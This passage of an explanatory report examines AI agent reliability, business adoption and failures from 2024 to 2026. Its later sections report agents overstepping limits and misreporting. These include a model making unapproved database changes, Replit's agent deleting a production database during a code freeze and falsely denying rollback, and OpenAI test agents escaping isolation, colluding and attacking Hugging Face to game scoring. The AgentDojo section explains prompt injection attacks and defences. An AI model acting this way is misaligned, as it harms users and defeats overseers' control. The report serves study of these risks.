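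GPT-4o, the best of 12 models, completed 61.2% of the retail tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks, but its pass^8 in retail, the chance of completing the same task in all eight attempts, was below 25%. If all the retail tasks had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been 0.612⁸, or about 2%, and if GPT-4o had been perfectly consistent, it would have been 61%. So GPT-4o could complete some tasks nearly every time, while its results on many others varied between attempts. The researchers had set GPT-4o to vary its wording as little as possible, so much of this variation probably came from how the simulated customer phrased things.

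Yao and colleagues also examined 36 retail failures. In 55%, the agent used a wrong detail in a tool call or gave the customer incomplete or incorrect information. In 25%, it made the wrong kind of decision. For example, the policy allowed only one exchange per order, but the agent exchanged one item before asking about the other, so the customer couldn't exchange the second. In 19%, it dealt with only part of the request. When the researchers removed the policy from the prompt, GPT-4o's airline score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, but its retail score fell by only 4.4 points. It seems to have relied on common sense for most of the retail tasks.

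Researchers have since criticized the scoring. Some tasks require the agent to refuse a request, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline tasks, more than GPT-4o. It also scores 38% on pass^k for any *k*, because it does the same thing every time. Another team found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. Yao and colleagues themselves pointed out that an agent could also pass after returning an item without asking the customer to confirm, which the policy forbids.

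The airline scores from 2024 are therefore poor evidence of how well agents worked. The retail result is better evidence, since an agent that does nothing scores only 6% there. Errors in the answer key also can't easily explain the drop from 61% to under 25%, because an agent that fails a task every time lowers both figures equally.

### Has consistency improved?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured consistency separately from average success. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on the 26 airline tasks without known errors and on GAIA, a set of 165 research and file-handling tasks for a general assistant. Each agent attempted each task five times. If *q* is the share of runs that succeeded, the task's consistency is

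(2q − 1)²

This equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The first agent in the example above would score 1 and the second 0.

All the models, including the newest, had low consistency. Overall reliability also covers how well an agent copes with changed conditions and how well its stated confidence matches its results. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents usually coped with technical faults, such as a tool that returned an error, but many had more trouble when a customer reworded a request, such as writing "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

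But the consistency score can fall when an agent improves. Suppose a new model completes four runs out of five on a task that its predecessor always failed. Its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.36, although any user would prefer the new model, and its pass^2 rises from 0 to 60%. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem, but part of the reason may be that smaller models fail more tasks every time. The wider measure of consistency also counts whether an agent takes the same actions in the same order, which matters to an auditor but not to most customers.

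Inconsistency makes rare errors hard to find before an agent goes into use. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, ran nine models repeatedly on 20 business tasks and compared the database before and after each run. One task required the agent to wait for a committee's approval before making a change. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, made the change without approval in 5 of 32 runs. A single test would miss an error this frequent 84% of the time, and a tester would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. No model made an unauthorised change in every run of any task. Stronger models made unauthorised changes on fewer tasks, and Opus 4.6 made them only on this one. Part of the variation came from a setting, used in all the runs and by most companies, that adds some randomness to the model's output.

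### Can language models plan?

Researchers disagree about whether agents fail because of something language models can't do or because of weaknesses that more training can fix. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) took the first view, arguing that language models can suggest plans but can't reliably work out a sequence of actions in which each makes the next possible, or check such a sequence for mistakes.

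The researchers tested the models on formal puzzles in which a program can check every plan. On average, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked. In Blocksworld, where the model has to rearrange stacks of blocks, Claude 3 Opus did best, solving 59.3% of 600 problems. When the researchers disguised the puzzles by renaming the actions and objects, it solved none. Renaming doesn't affect ordinary planning software, so they concluded that the models were recalling similar plans from their training data.

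Self-checking didn't help either. When the task was to colour a network so that no two connected points shared a colour, GPT-4 was no better at checking answers than at finding them. Its results got worse when it criticised its own answers, because it failed to recognise correct ones and replaced them. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore proposed that models suggest plans and separate programs or human experts check them.

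Sinha and colleagues think many of these failures have been misdiagnosed. Their adding task gave models the plan, and models still failed when the task was long, so failing a long task doesn't prove that a model can't plan. Training also made a large difference to how many steps a model could carry out in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six without written reasoning, while GPT-5 managed 2,176 with it. This doesn't show that GPT-5 plans well, because the task didn't require planning.

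METR's results are harder to reconcile with the claim that language models can't plan. By 2026, agents completed many software tasks that take a person several hours, without being given a step-by-step plan. Kambhampati and colleagues could reply that reasoning models are not the systems they criticised, and they did write that training on step-by-step solutions changes the nature of the problem. They could also point out that an agent can run its code to see whether it works, which is the kind of outside check they recommended.

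Their claim about self-checking has held up better. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task. Newer models were better calibrated: their average confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But a perfectly calibrated agent may still give its user no idea which tasks to check, for example if it completes 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence on every one. Agents' ability to tell their successes from their failures improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse at it than older ones.

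The evidence that training improves reliability is strongest where developers seem to have targeted a specific weakness. Reasoning models stopped repeating their own errors in the adding task, and Rabanser and colleagues suspect that calibration improved because developers trained for it. Consistency improved much less over the same two years. It may be harder to train, or developers may have put less effort into it, since most benchmarks score agents on their average performance.

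## What work did companies hand over to agents?

Companies had to decide whether to use agents without knowing how reliable they would be at a particular job. Their choices are hard to determine because surveys and press releases often don't distinguish between exploring agents, piloting them, running them in production and letting them make decisions without review.

A company can put an agent into production without letting it make decisions. Suppose a retailer is considering an agent for refunds. It is exploring while its managers read brochures and talk to suppliers, and it is running a pilot when it tries the agent on a few hundred old requests. The agent is in production once it works on real requests every day, even if it only recommends refunds and a clerk has to approve each one. The retailer has handed over the decision only when the agent can issue refunds without that approval.

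### Klarna's assistant

The best-known case comes from customer service. On 27 February 2024 Klarna (2024), a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month. These made up two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and the company equated them with the work of 700 full-time staff. Customers resolved their problems in under two minutes, compared with 11 before, and were as satisfied as with a person. Repeat enquiries fell by 25%. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit in 2024.

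All these figures are Klarna's own. OpenAI's *Klarna* repeats them, but OpenAI was the supplier, so this isn't independent confirmation.

Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, explained some of the company's figures in a CBS News interview, *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*. Klarna used outside contractors for customer service, and the number it needed had fallen from about 3,000 on average to a little more than 2,000. So the assistant took two-thirds of the chats but, if the figure of 700 is right, replaced only about a quarter of the people. This is most likely because it got the easy questions, though the contractors may also have done work other than chats, or finished conversations that the assistant had started.

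The same explanation could account for much of the improvement in speed, because answering a question about when a payment is due takes less time than handling a disputed bill, whether a person or an AI answers. The drop in repeat enquiries is also ambiguous, since customers come back less often if the first answer was right but also if they have given up.

Siemiatkowski described the $40 million as the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for contractors that year and what it now expected to pay them. If the assistant kept up its first month's pace, the saving would be around $1.60 per conversation. The newsletter Fintech Takes compared the claim with the accounts in Klarna's share prospectus. Customer service and operations cost $287 million in 2022, $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024, so costs fell by more in 2023, before the assistant was introduced, than in 2024, its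 first year. Costs might have risen in 2024 without the assistant, so the accounts don't refute the claim, but they alone don't show how much of the saving came from AI.

It is also unclear how much the assistant decided. Klarna already had a copilot for its service staff, but Siemiatkowski said the new system resolved customers' issues on its own. The announcement lists refunds, returns, cancellations and disputes among the things the assistant could handle, but doesn't specify whether it could, for instance, settle a dispute in a customer's favour without anyone's approval.

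The technology writer Gergely Orosz tried Klarna's assistant in 2024 and was underwhelmed. According to *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025), it recited the company's documents accurately and soon passed him on to a person, so he thought of it as a filter in front of customer support. One person's test can't show how the assistant handled a typical case, but it fits the evidence that most of the difficult work stayed with people.

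### Did Klarna go back to people?

In December 2024 Siemiatkowski still said that AI could "already do all of the jobs that we as humans do" (Thomson, 2024, *Klarna CEO Stops Hiring*). But in May 2025 he told Bloomberg that Klarna had focused too much on cost when it organised customer service, and that the result was "lower quality". He said customers must always be able to reach a person.

The change in staffing was tiny, though many reports presented it as a reversal. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), which carried the Bloomberg interview, describes a pilot with two new customer service workers, who chose their own hours and worked remotely. Klarna hoped that people like them would eventually replace "the few thousand human agents" it was still paying contractors for. The company had already promised customers the option of speaking to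 a person in its February 2024 announcement. Siemiatkowski expected Klarna's own workforce to shrink further, from 3,000 to about 2,500 within a year, and a spokesperson told Ivanova that the company was "very much still AI-first".

Klarna's admission about quality seems to conflict with its statements, before and after, that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human staff. Both could be true if the assistant did well on the simple questions that make up most conversations, while customers with complicated problems got worse service than before. The second group would barely change an average satisfaction score. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, gave a similar explanation to Customer Experience Dive (2025). She said customers had complained of generic answers and the assistant couldn't handle more nuanced questions.

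The size of Klarna's workforce is poor evidence either way. Reuters' *Sweden's Klarna says AI chatbots help shrink headcount* (2024) linked hundreds of lost jobs to the company's use of AI for customer queries. But the people the assistant replaced worked for contractors and weren't on Klarna's payroll. The payroll shrank mainly because Klarna had stopped hiring in October 2023 and didn't replace most of those who left. Siemiatkowski credits AI with making that possible, but his claim is about the whole company, not one chatbot.

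He later said that Klarna had "over indexed" on using AI to cut costs and had spent six months correcting course, according to Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025). Two months later, in November 2025, he told investors that the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved $60 million. Customer Experience Dive pointed out that Klarna's spending on customer service and operations had risen 19%, from $42 million to $50 million, between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025. But Klarna also had 32% more active customers, so its cost per customer fell by about 10%.

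The increase from 700 to 853 is 22%, which is also less than the growth in customers, so there is little sign that the assistant had taken on work it couldn't do in 2024. In May 2025 Klarna still credited it with handling two-thirds of enquiries and reducing repeat issues by 25%, the same figures as in its first month. The third figure, an 82% improvement in response times, is the old drop from 11 minutes to two. Either the assistant had hardly changed in fifteen months or Klarna hadn't updated its figures.

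Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030* reports that in February 2026 Siemiatkowski predicted Klarna would have fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030, largely because of AI. He expected the remaining jobs to depend on relationships with retailers and customers. Klarna has begun to offer a small group of early users the kind of assistant that Norvig and Gates predicted. According to Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings*, it can book a restaurant table or a babysitter and draft email replies for the user to approve.

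### What other companies delegated

In October 2024 the software company Salesforce made Agentforce generally available. Companies use it to build customer service and sales agents. A company chooses which topics its agent may handle and which actions it may take, such as looking up an order or changing an appointment. It also decides when the agent must pass a conversation to an employee. The agent then chooses among the permitted actions.

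One Agentforce customer might let its agent issue refunds, while another might only let its agent answer questions, so the number of companies that have bought the product doesn't show how many decisions they have handed over.

Salesforce's initial list price was $2 per conversation. Klarna's assistant apparently saved less than that per conversation, so a company with similar savings would have lost money at the list price, although large customers can usually negotiate. An agent that answers only easy questions has to be cheap, because those questions didn't cost much to answer before.

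Companies that used agents for other work drew the line in different places. Deloitte described several of them in an article from late 2025:

| Company | What the agent does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Mapfre, an insurer | Routine work on claims, such as damage assessments | Approve communication with customers and anything that may carry risk |
| Toyota | Tracks each vehicle from before manufacture until it reaches the dealership | Use the information to deal with delays |
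| HPE, a technology company | Analyses data, draws charts and writes reports for internal performance reviews | Use the reports |

Klarna let its assistant talk to customers, which Mapfre considered too sensitive to leave to an agent. Mapfre's agents assessed damage, which affects how much an insurer pays, so they may have had more influence over money than Klarna's, even though a person could overrule them.

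Toyota's agent only gathered information, which saved staff from looking through 50 to 100 screens on an old mainframe computer. Toyota planned to have it identify delays and draft emails about them next, but it would still only be proposing an action. HPE was still developing its agent, Alfred, when Deloitte described it.

Deloitte chose these examples for an article about successful companies, so they probably show agents at their best. Even so, the companies let the agents do little alone.

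### What the surveys counted

Survey estimates of the share of companies involved with agents range from 11% to 81%, mainly because the surveys had different respondents and questions. Deloitte conducted the earliest large one, *State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025), between July and September 2024 and published it in January 2025. Gartner polled a webinar audience in January 2025, according to MSP Channel's *Gartner predicts over 40% of Agentic AI projects will Be cancelled*.

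Deloitte did two more surveys in 2025. The article with the Mapfre example gives results from one, and Deloitte used the other in its predictions for 2026. In October, Gartner (2025) published a survey of executives in charge of marketing technology.

| Survey | Who answered | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, mid-2024 | 2,773 directors and executives in 14 countries | Exploring the development of autonomous agents | 26% to a large extent, 42% to some extent |
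| Gartner, January 2025 | 3,412 people at a webinar | Investment in agents | 19% significant, 42% conservative |
| Deloitte, 2025 | Companies | Stage reached | 30% exploring, 38% piloting, 14% ready to deploy, 11% in production |
| Deloitte, 2025 | Nearly 550 US business leaders | Belief that their company is mature in automation with agents | 28% |
| Gartner, October 2025 | Marketing technology leaders | Piloting agents or already using them | 81% |

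The 26% and 42% add up to 68% of companies exploring agents in 2024, but the survey didn't measure how many were adopting them. Deloitte asked only about "exploring autonomous agent development", and a few meetings would count as exploring to some extent. When Deloitte asked about stages the following year, about one company in nine had agents in production, and another 35% had no formal strategy for agents.

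The 81% includes both pilots and finished projects, so it can't be compared with the 11%. People who run marketing technology are also likely to try new software sooner than most. The 28% instead reflects how business leaders rate their own companies. Of the same leaders, 80% considered their companies mature in basic automation, such as software that copies data from one form to another.

In Gartner's survey, 45% of marketing executives with agents in pilots or production said that suppliers' agents fell short of the business performance they had been promised. Yet 89% of those piloting or using agents expected significant benefits from their own projects. If both percentages refer to the same people, at least a third held both views. They may have had good reasons, such as plans to build their own agents, but the overlap suggests that confidence is a poor guide to whether agents work.

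The research firm CB Insights surveyed more than 40 customers of agent companies in March 2025, and nearly half named reliability as a problem (Lazzaro, 2025, *Some AI agent customers say reality doesn't match the hype*). One had received partly processed information and invented facts. Others had trouble connecting agents to their existing software, or worried about giving them access to sensitive data. The sample is too small for exact percentages, and it leaves out companies that had decided against buying an agent. Still, the customers complained of the same unreliability that researchers had found in controlled tests.

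### Relabelled products and cancelled projects

In June 2025 Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. Its analyst Anushree Verma called most current projects early experiments "mostly driven by hype". The Nation Thailand's *Over 40% of agentic AI projects will be cancelled* reports that she also thought the models of the time weren't mature enough to pursue complex business goals on their own or to follow nuanced instructions over time.

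Gartner accused many suppliers of "agent washing", or selling chatbots, assistants and older automation software as agents. It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents actually sold them. Gartner's criteria aren't clear, so this figure is best taken as an opinion about the market. But the complaint is plausible. Lazzaro noted that some suppliers used "agent" for systems that act independently and others for those that follow a fixed procedure, and that many tools once sold as assistants had become agents.

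If that is right, the adoption surveys probably overstate how many companies had agents, since a manager whose supplier has renamed its chatbot an "agent" may sincerely report having an agent in production. Relabelling also makes the cancellation forecast harder to interpret. A company might cancel a project because agents don't work, or because it discovers that the product it bought isn't an agent. Verma said that many supposedly agentic projects didn't need an agent.

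A cancellation rate of 40% would not be especially bad. Companies run pilots partly to learn which projects to drop, and by Deloitte's count 70% of generative AI pilots had never reached full production.

The forecast also changed as others repeated it. Deloitte wrote that, according to Gartner, over 40% of projects would "fail" because companies' old computer systems couldn't support them, but Gartner gave cost, value and risk as the reasons in its announcement. Consultancies like Deloitte help companies replace old computer systems.

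Two months after predicting the cancellations, Gartner (2025) forecast that 40% of business applications would include agents for specific tasks by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%. Its earlier forecast for business software had been 33% by 2028. The new forecast is compatible with the predicted cancellations because it covers software features, not projects, and a supplier can add an agent to an application whether or not any customer switches it on. Suppliers also use the word "agent" freely, so the 40% may be the easiest of Gartner's forecasts to fulfil.

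### How the business forecasts fared

The cautious part of Baris Sarer's forecast for 2024, that companies would pilot agents but not automate on a large scale, held up well. Deloitte's survey from that summer found that companies were doing a lot of exploring. Klarna came as close as any well-known company to handing a whole department to an AI system, but it still needed more than 2,000 people for customer service. It no longer needed 700 contractors, which is an exception to Sarer's prediction that AI wouldn't affect the size of the workforce in 2024, but that number is probably too small to count against the prediction.

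Deloitte's forecast that 25% of companies using generative AI would launch agent pilots in 2025 almost certainly came true. In its survey that year, 38% of companies were piloting agents, not counting those that had already finished their pilots. The survey wasn't limited to companies that used generative AI, but limiting it would most likely have raised the figure. The forecast of 50% for 2027 also looks achievable.

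These were easy targets, and the 11% in production is a better measure of progress. Applying the 30% success rate of earlier generative AI pilots to the 38% of companies with agent pilots gives a similar figure (0.30 × 0.38 = 11.4%). The match is partly luck, since the agents in production in 2025 came from earlier pilots than those counted in the 38%. Even so, the figures give no sign that agents were moving from trial to regular use much faster than chatbots and copilots had.

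Gartner's prediction that agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028 can't be judged yet, and perhaps never will be. None of the surveys measured the share of decisions that agents made without review, and nobody seems to measure it regularly. The surveys counted companies, so a company with one agent sorting emails counted as much as one that had automated its whole accounts department.

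The limited evidence suggests that the share was low in 2025. In an article that quoted Gartner's 15% as a sign of momentum, Deloitte called agents that assist human workers "today's reality" and placed true autonomy in a future with artificial general intelligence. In its predictions for 2026, which Sarer co-wrote, Deloitte expected companies to keep humans in the loop for complex work, with only the most advanced starting to prepare to put humans on the loop instead.

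Companies could measure the share of work they hand to agents. The scaffold can record every tool call an agent makes and whether anyone approved it. Companies would also have to count the decisions that people make, which nobody normally writes down, and agree on how to weigh them. The weighting matters a lot. According to Klarna's figures from early 2024, its assistant handled 67% of customer service chats but replaced only 23% of the staff.

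## What goes wrong when an agent acts unchecked?

Companies had reasons besides unreliability to keep people involved. An AI system can make a false statement that someone acts on, follow instructions planted by an outsider, destroy something while doing its job, or do things outside its job. The best-known case of a costly false statement involved a chatbot, but the other cases below involve agents.

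### False statements

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, discounts for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the discount after travelling, within 90 days of buying the ticket, but it linked to a page on the same website that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt spent about C$1,640 on two flights and applied for the discount within a week, but the airline didn't pay.

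Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's small-claims tribunal. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information given by its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this argument in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity" and called it "a remarkable submission". Later accounts, such as The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, attribute the phrase "a separate legal entity" to the airline, but it was Rivers's paraphrase.

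Rivers found that Air Canada had been negligent. It owed its customer a duty of care, it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. The airline pointed out that the correct information was elsewhere on its site, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. In February 2024 he awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (The fares itemised in the ruling actually give damages of C$670.88, because two of its sums are each $10 out.)

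This probably wasn't a failure of generative AI. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chatbot may well have been an older system that returned answers written in advance, in which case a person wrote the mistake. It also wasn't acting as an agent, since it only supplied text and Moffatt bought the tickets. An agent with the same wrong information could have bought the tickets itself, and its user might never have seen the link to the correct page.

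### Instructions from strangers

Prompt injection is text placed in material that an agent reads, which the agent wrongly follows as an instruction. An attacker can plant such text without access to the user's computer, for example by emailing the user or writing something on a web page that the agent will visit.

Agents are vulnerable to this because the user's goal and everything the agent reads reach the model as one text. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the model has no formal way to distinguish instructions from data. Developers can label outside material and train models not to obey it, but the labels are also text, and training only makes models less likely to obey. The same weakness mostly produces bad answers in a chatbot, but it can do more harm in an agent, which may have access to its user's email or bank account.

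AgentDojo measures how often such attacks succeed. It simulates an office suite, a messaging service, a travel agency and a bank, with 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 goals an attacker might have, such as sending money to a stranger. The researchers paired every task with every goal in the same setting:

(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629 cases

In each case, the agent comes across the attacker's text while working on the user's task. A program then checks the final state of the accounts and files. The researchers didn't use a language model as the judge because the attacker's text might have fooled it too.

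The table shows results for six of the ten models. A task completed under attack counts only if the agent did no harm along the way.

| Model | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacker's goal achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.4% | 54.1% | 28.6% |
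| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.9% | 34.7% | 8.4% |
| Command R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 1.0% |

The weakest models look the safest, probably because they often couldn't carry out the attacker's task. Claude 3 Opus is an exception, since it completed nearly as many tasks as GPT-4o but attacks on it succeeded only about a quarter as often. Success also depended on the setting and the attacker's goal. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time in the messaging service, where the attacker controlled much of what the agent read, but one goal that required two unrelated actions was never fully achieved.

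Debenedetti and colleagues then added defences to GPT-4o, some of which did not make it less useful. When the user's request was repeated after every action, GPT-4o completed 85.5% of its tasks without an attack, up from 69.0%, presumably because its output stayed closer to the original request. Attacks still succeeded in 27.8% of cases, and the researchers doubted that this defence would stop an attacker who knew about it. A separate program that stopped the agent whenever it detected an injection cut successful attacks to about 8%. But it raised so many false alarms that GPT-4o completed only 21.1% of its tasks under attack, less than half as many as with no defence.

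The most effective defence had the model choose the tools it needed before it read anything from outside, and withheld the rest. An agent that is summarising emails, for example, doesn't need to send any. This cut the share of attacks that succeeded to 7.5%, and GPT-4o completed slightly more tasks under attack than it had without the defence. But in 17% of cases, the tools needed for the task were also enough for the attack. An agent that pays bills, for example, must be able to send money. The defence also fails if the agent has to read something before it knows what to do next. Choosing steps in response to new information is much of what makes an agent useful, so the main drawback of this defence is lost autonomy, which the test scores hardly reflect.

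Researchers were still using AgentDojo in 2026, and by then it had grown to more than 900 pairs of tasks and attacks, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers through all four settings and found that their behaviour varied substantially. It also examined whether comparisons between models hold when the attack arrives by a different route, and its title suggests that they may not. The 2024 success rates are therefore a poor guide to any particular model in use now.

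### Destructive mistakes

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent, which builds and runs applications, deleted the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's production database, the live database his application used. Lemkin was about nine days into a public experiment with the agent. He wrote on X that the deletion happened "during a code freeze and shutdown", when the agent was supposed to change nothing. The Stack quotes him asking how anyone could use the tool in production "if it ignores all orders and deletes your database".

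The agent then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, was impossible because every version of the database was gone. He later posted that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work", as LatestLY reports. Little data seems to have been lost for good, but only because he tried the rollback anyway. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options.

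Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable". According to NDTV, he said Replit kept backups that a user could restore with one click, and he promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. The company also began automatically separating development databases from production ones, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Lemkin's and Masad's accounts agree on the main facts, so this case is better supported than most stories about agents on social media.

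The underlying fault was probably that the code freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had access to the live database. Replit's changes address this. A model can fail to follow an instruction at any step, as the customer-service tests showed, so removing the access is much safer, provided that the agent can't get it back.

### Actions beyond the task

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack software when some agents broke out of their isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that was never meant for release and had fewer safeguards than the company's public products. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026),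 about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks with no solution and looked for another way to pass. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored, whereas OpenAI puts more weight on attempts to look up solutions. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway, while others refused. The agents obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data but gained nothing in the test, because they were trying to get around a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include. METR's figures are approximate, since its investigators had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts.

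### From getting stuck to getting through

Agents that failed in 2024 often got stuck or gave up too early, as GPT-4 did in WebArena. But the agents in OpenAI's test rarely gave up, even when a task was impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

As agents become more capable, unfinished tasks can turn into incidents even if the agents are no more inclined to break rules. Suppose an agent meets 100 obstacles and tries forbidden workarounds for ten of them. If one of the ten works, its owner has one incident to deal with and many unfinished tasks. If nine work, there are nine incidents, and the agent may report all nine tasks as complete. The agent in TheAgentCompany that renamed a colleague tried a forbidden workaround, but it could do little harm with the tools and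 skills it had.

Training can also make agents more inclined to break rules. OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding them for completing tasks. A model can learn to earn the reward in ways its developers didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking. According to OpenAI, most reward hacks are simple shortcuts, such as finding the answer on a public website, but they have become more complex as models have improved. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools. The training reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI thinks may have contributed to the incident.

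Harmful mistakes on the WorkBench office tasks, however, had become much rarer by 2026. OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in the hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and scaffold. Although OpenAI made that measurement itself, after a serious embarrassment, an ordinary user in 2026 was plausibly less likely to suffer a harmful action on any one task than in 2024. But the worst actions had become far more serious, and they weren't confined to one incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. That number can't be turned into a rate because we don't know how many tasks agents had attempted.

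### Who answers for an agent?

An agent isn't a legal person, so nobody can sue or fine it. A former official of the US Federal Trade Commission told a panel in October 2026, "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company" (Keith, 2026, in *Panel*). But several companies may be involved in one agent, including the developer of the model, the supplier of the scaffold and the business that deployed it.

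The most settled point is that a company can't simply blame its software. Moffatt's case is the best-known ruling to this effect, but it carries little weight as a precedent. The tribunal handles claims of up to C$5,000, according to the law firm Lerners, and Business Law Today notes that its ruling isn't a court decision. California has since written much the same principle into law. Since January 2026, anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't defend themselves by arguing that it did so autonomously, as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains. They can still argue that their own conduct didn't lead to the injury or that others share the responsibility, according to The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*

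Under rules adopted in nearly every US state, a contract made by an "electronic agent" can bind its user even if no person reviewed it, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). An American whose agent booked a non-refundable trip for the wrong week would probably have to pay for it.

The division of responsibility between companies is much less clear. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II* describes responsibility for an agent's actions as unsettled in the United States. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court let a job applicant pursue the claim that a supplier of screening software was liable for discrimination as the employers' agent, but that ruling didn't decide the claim. Suppliers can also try to settle the matter by contract. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.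 Such a term may protect the provider from its customers, but it wouldn't normally bind an outsider harmed by the agent.

An appeals court considered one form of the question in August 2026. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose agent shopped on Amazon's website for its users, and in March a lower court barred the agent from the site. The appeals court lifted the ban because it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", not Perplexity, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under the hacking laws it relied on. Its reasoning is hard to apply to the Hugging Face intrusion, where no user had asked for anything.

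That intrusion has led to lawsuits, but none from Hugging Face, whose chief executive said he had no plans to sue. In September 2026 a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI under California's hacking law. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". The group doesn't claim that an agent hacked its own systems, and it bases its right to sue on the state's unfair competition law, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). A court could therefore dismiss the case without deciding who is responsible for an agent's actions. Florida's attorney general has also sued OpenAI, and California's sued on 16 November, alleging that the company's products lack adequate safeguards, according to Holtzclaw's *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026).

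Intent may be the hardest thing to prove. Hacking laws generally require that someone gained access knowingly or intentionally, and in August 2026 law firms were advising clients that no court had decided how this applies when a program causes the intrusion. A negligence claim avoids this problem because it requires only that the company failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. OpenAI's own technical report might help such a claim because it shows that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

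Negligence can also be hard to establish, as a working group in Singapore showed with a hypothetical case in May 2026. A woman tells her agent to sign her up for a class at midnight. The server that holds her data is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks it and leaks other people's personal information. The Business Times points out that the company that built the model has never heard of the server's owner, so it is hard to argue that the company owed the owner a duty of care. In the United States, two senators announced a bill in October 2026 that could make both the developers and the business users of agents liable, even criminally, when an agent hacks someone. The bill had not become law as of early November.

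## Can people oversee an agent without redoing its work?

A company that is responsible for its agent's mistakes has good reason to check the agent's work. But if checking takes as long as doing the work, the agent saves no time. A person can approve every action in advance, approve only the risky ones, review the work afterwards, or check a sample.

| Form of oversight | What it can catch | What it tends to miss | What it costs |
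|---|---|---|---|
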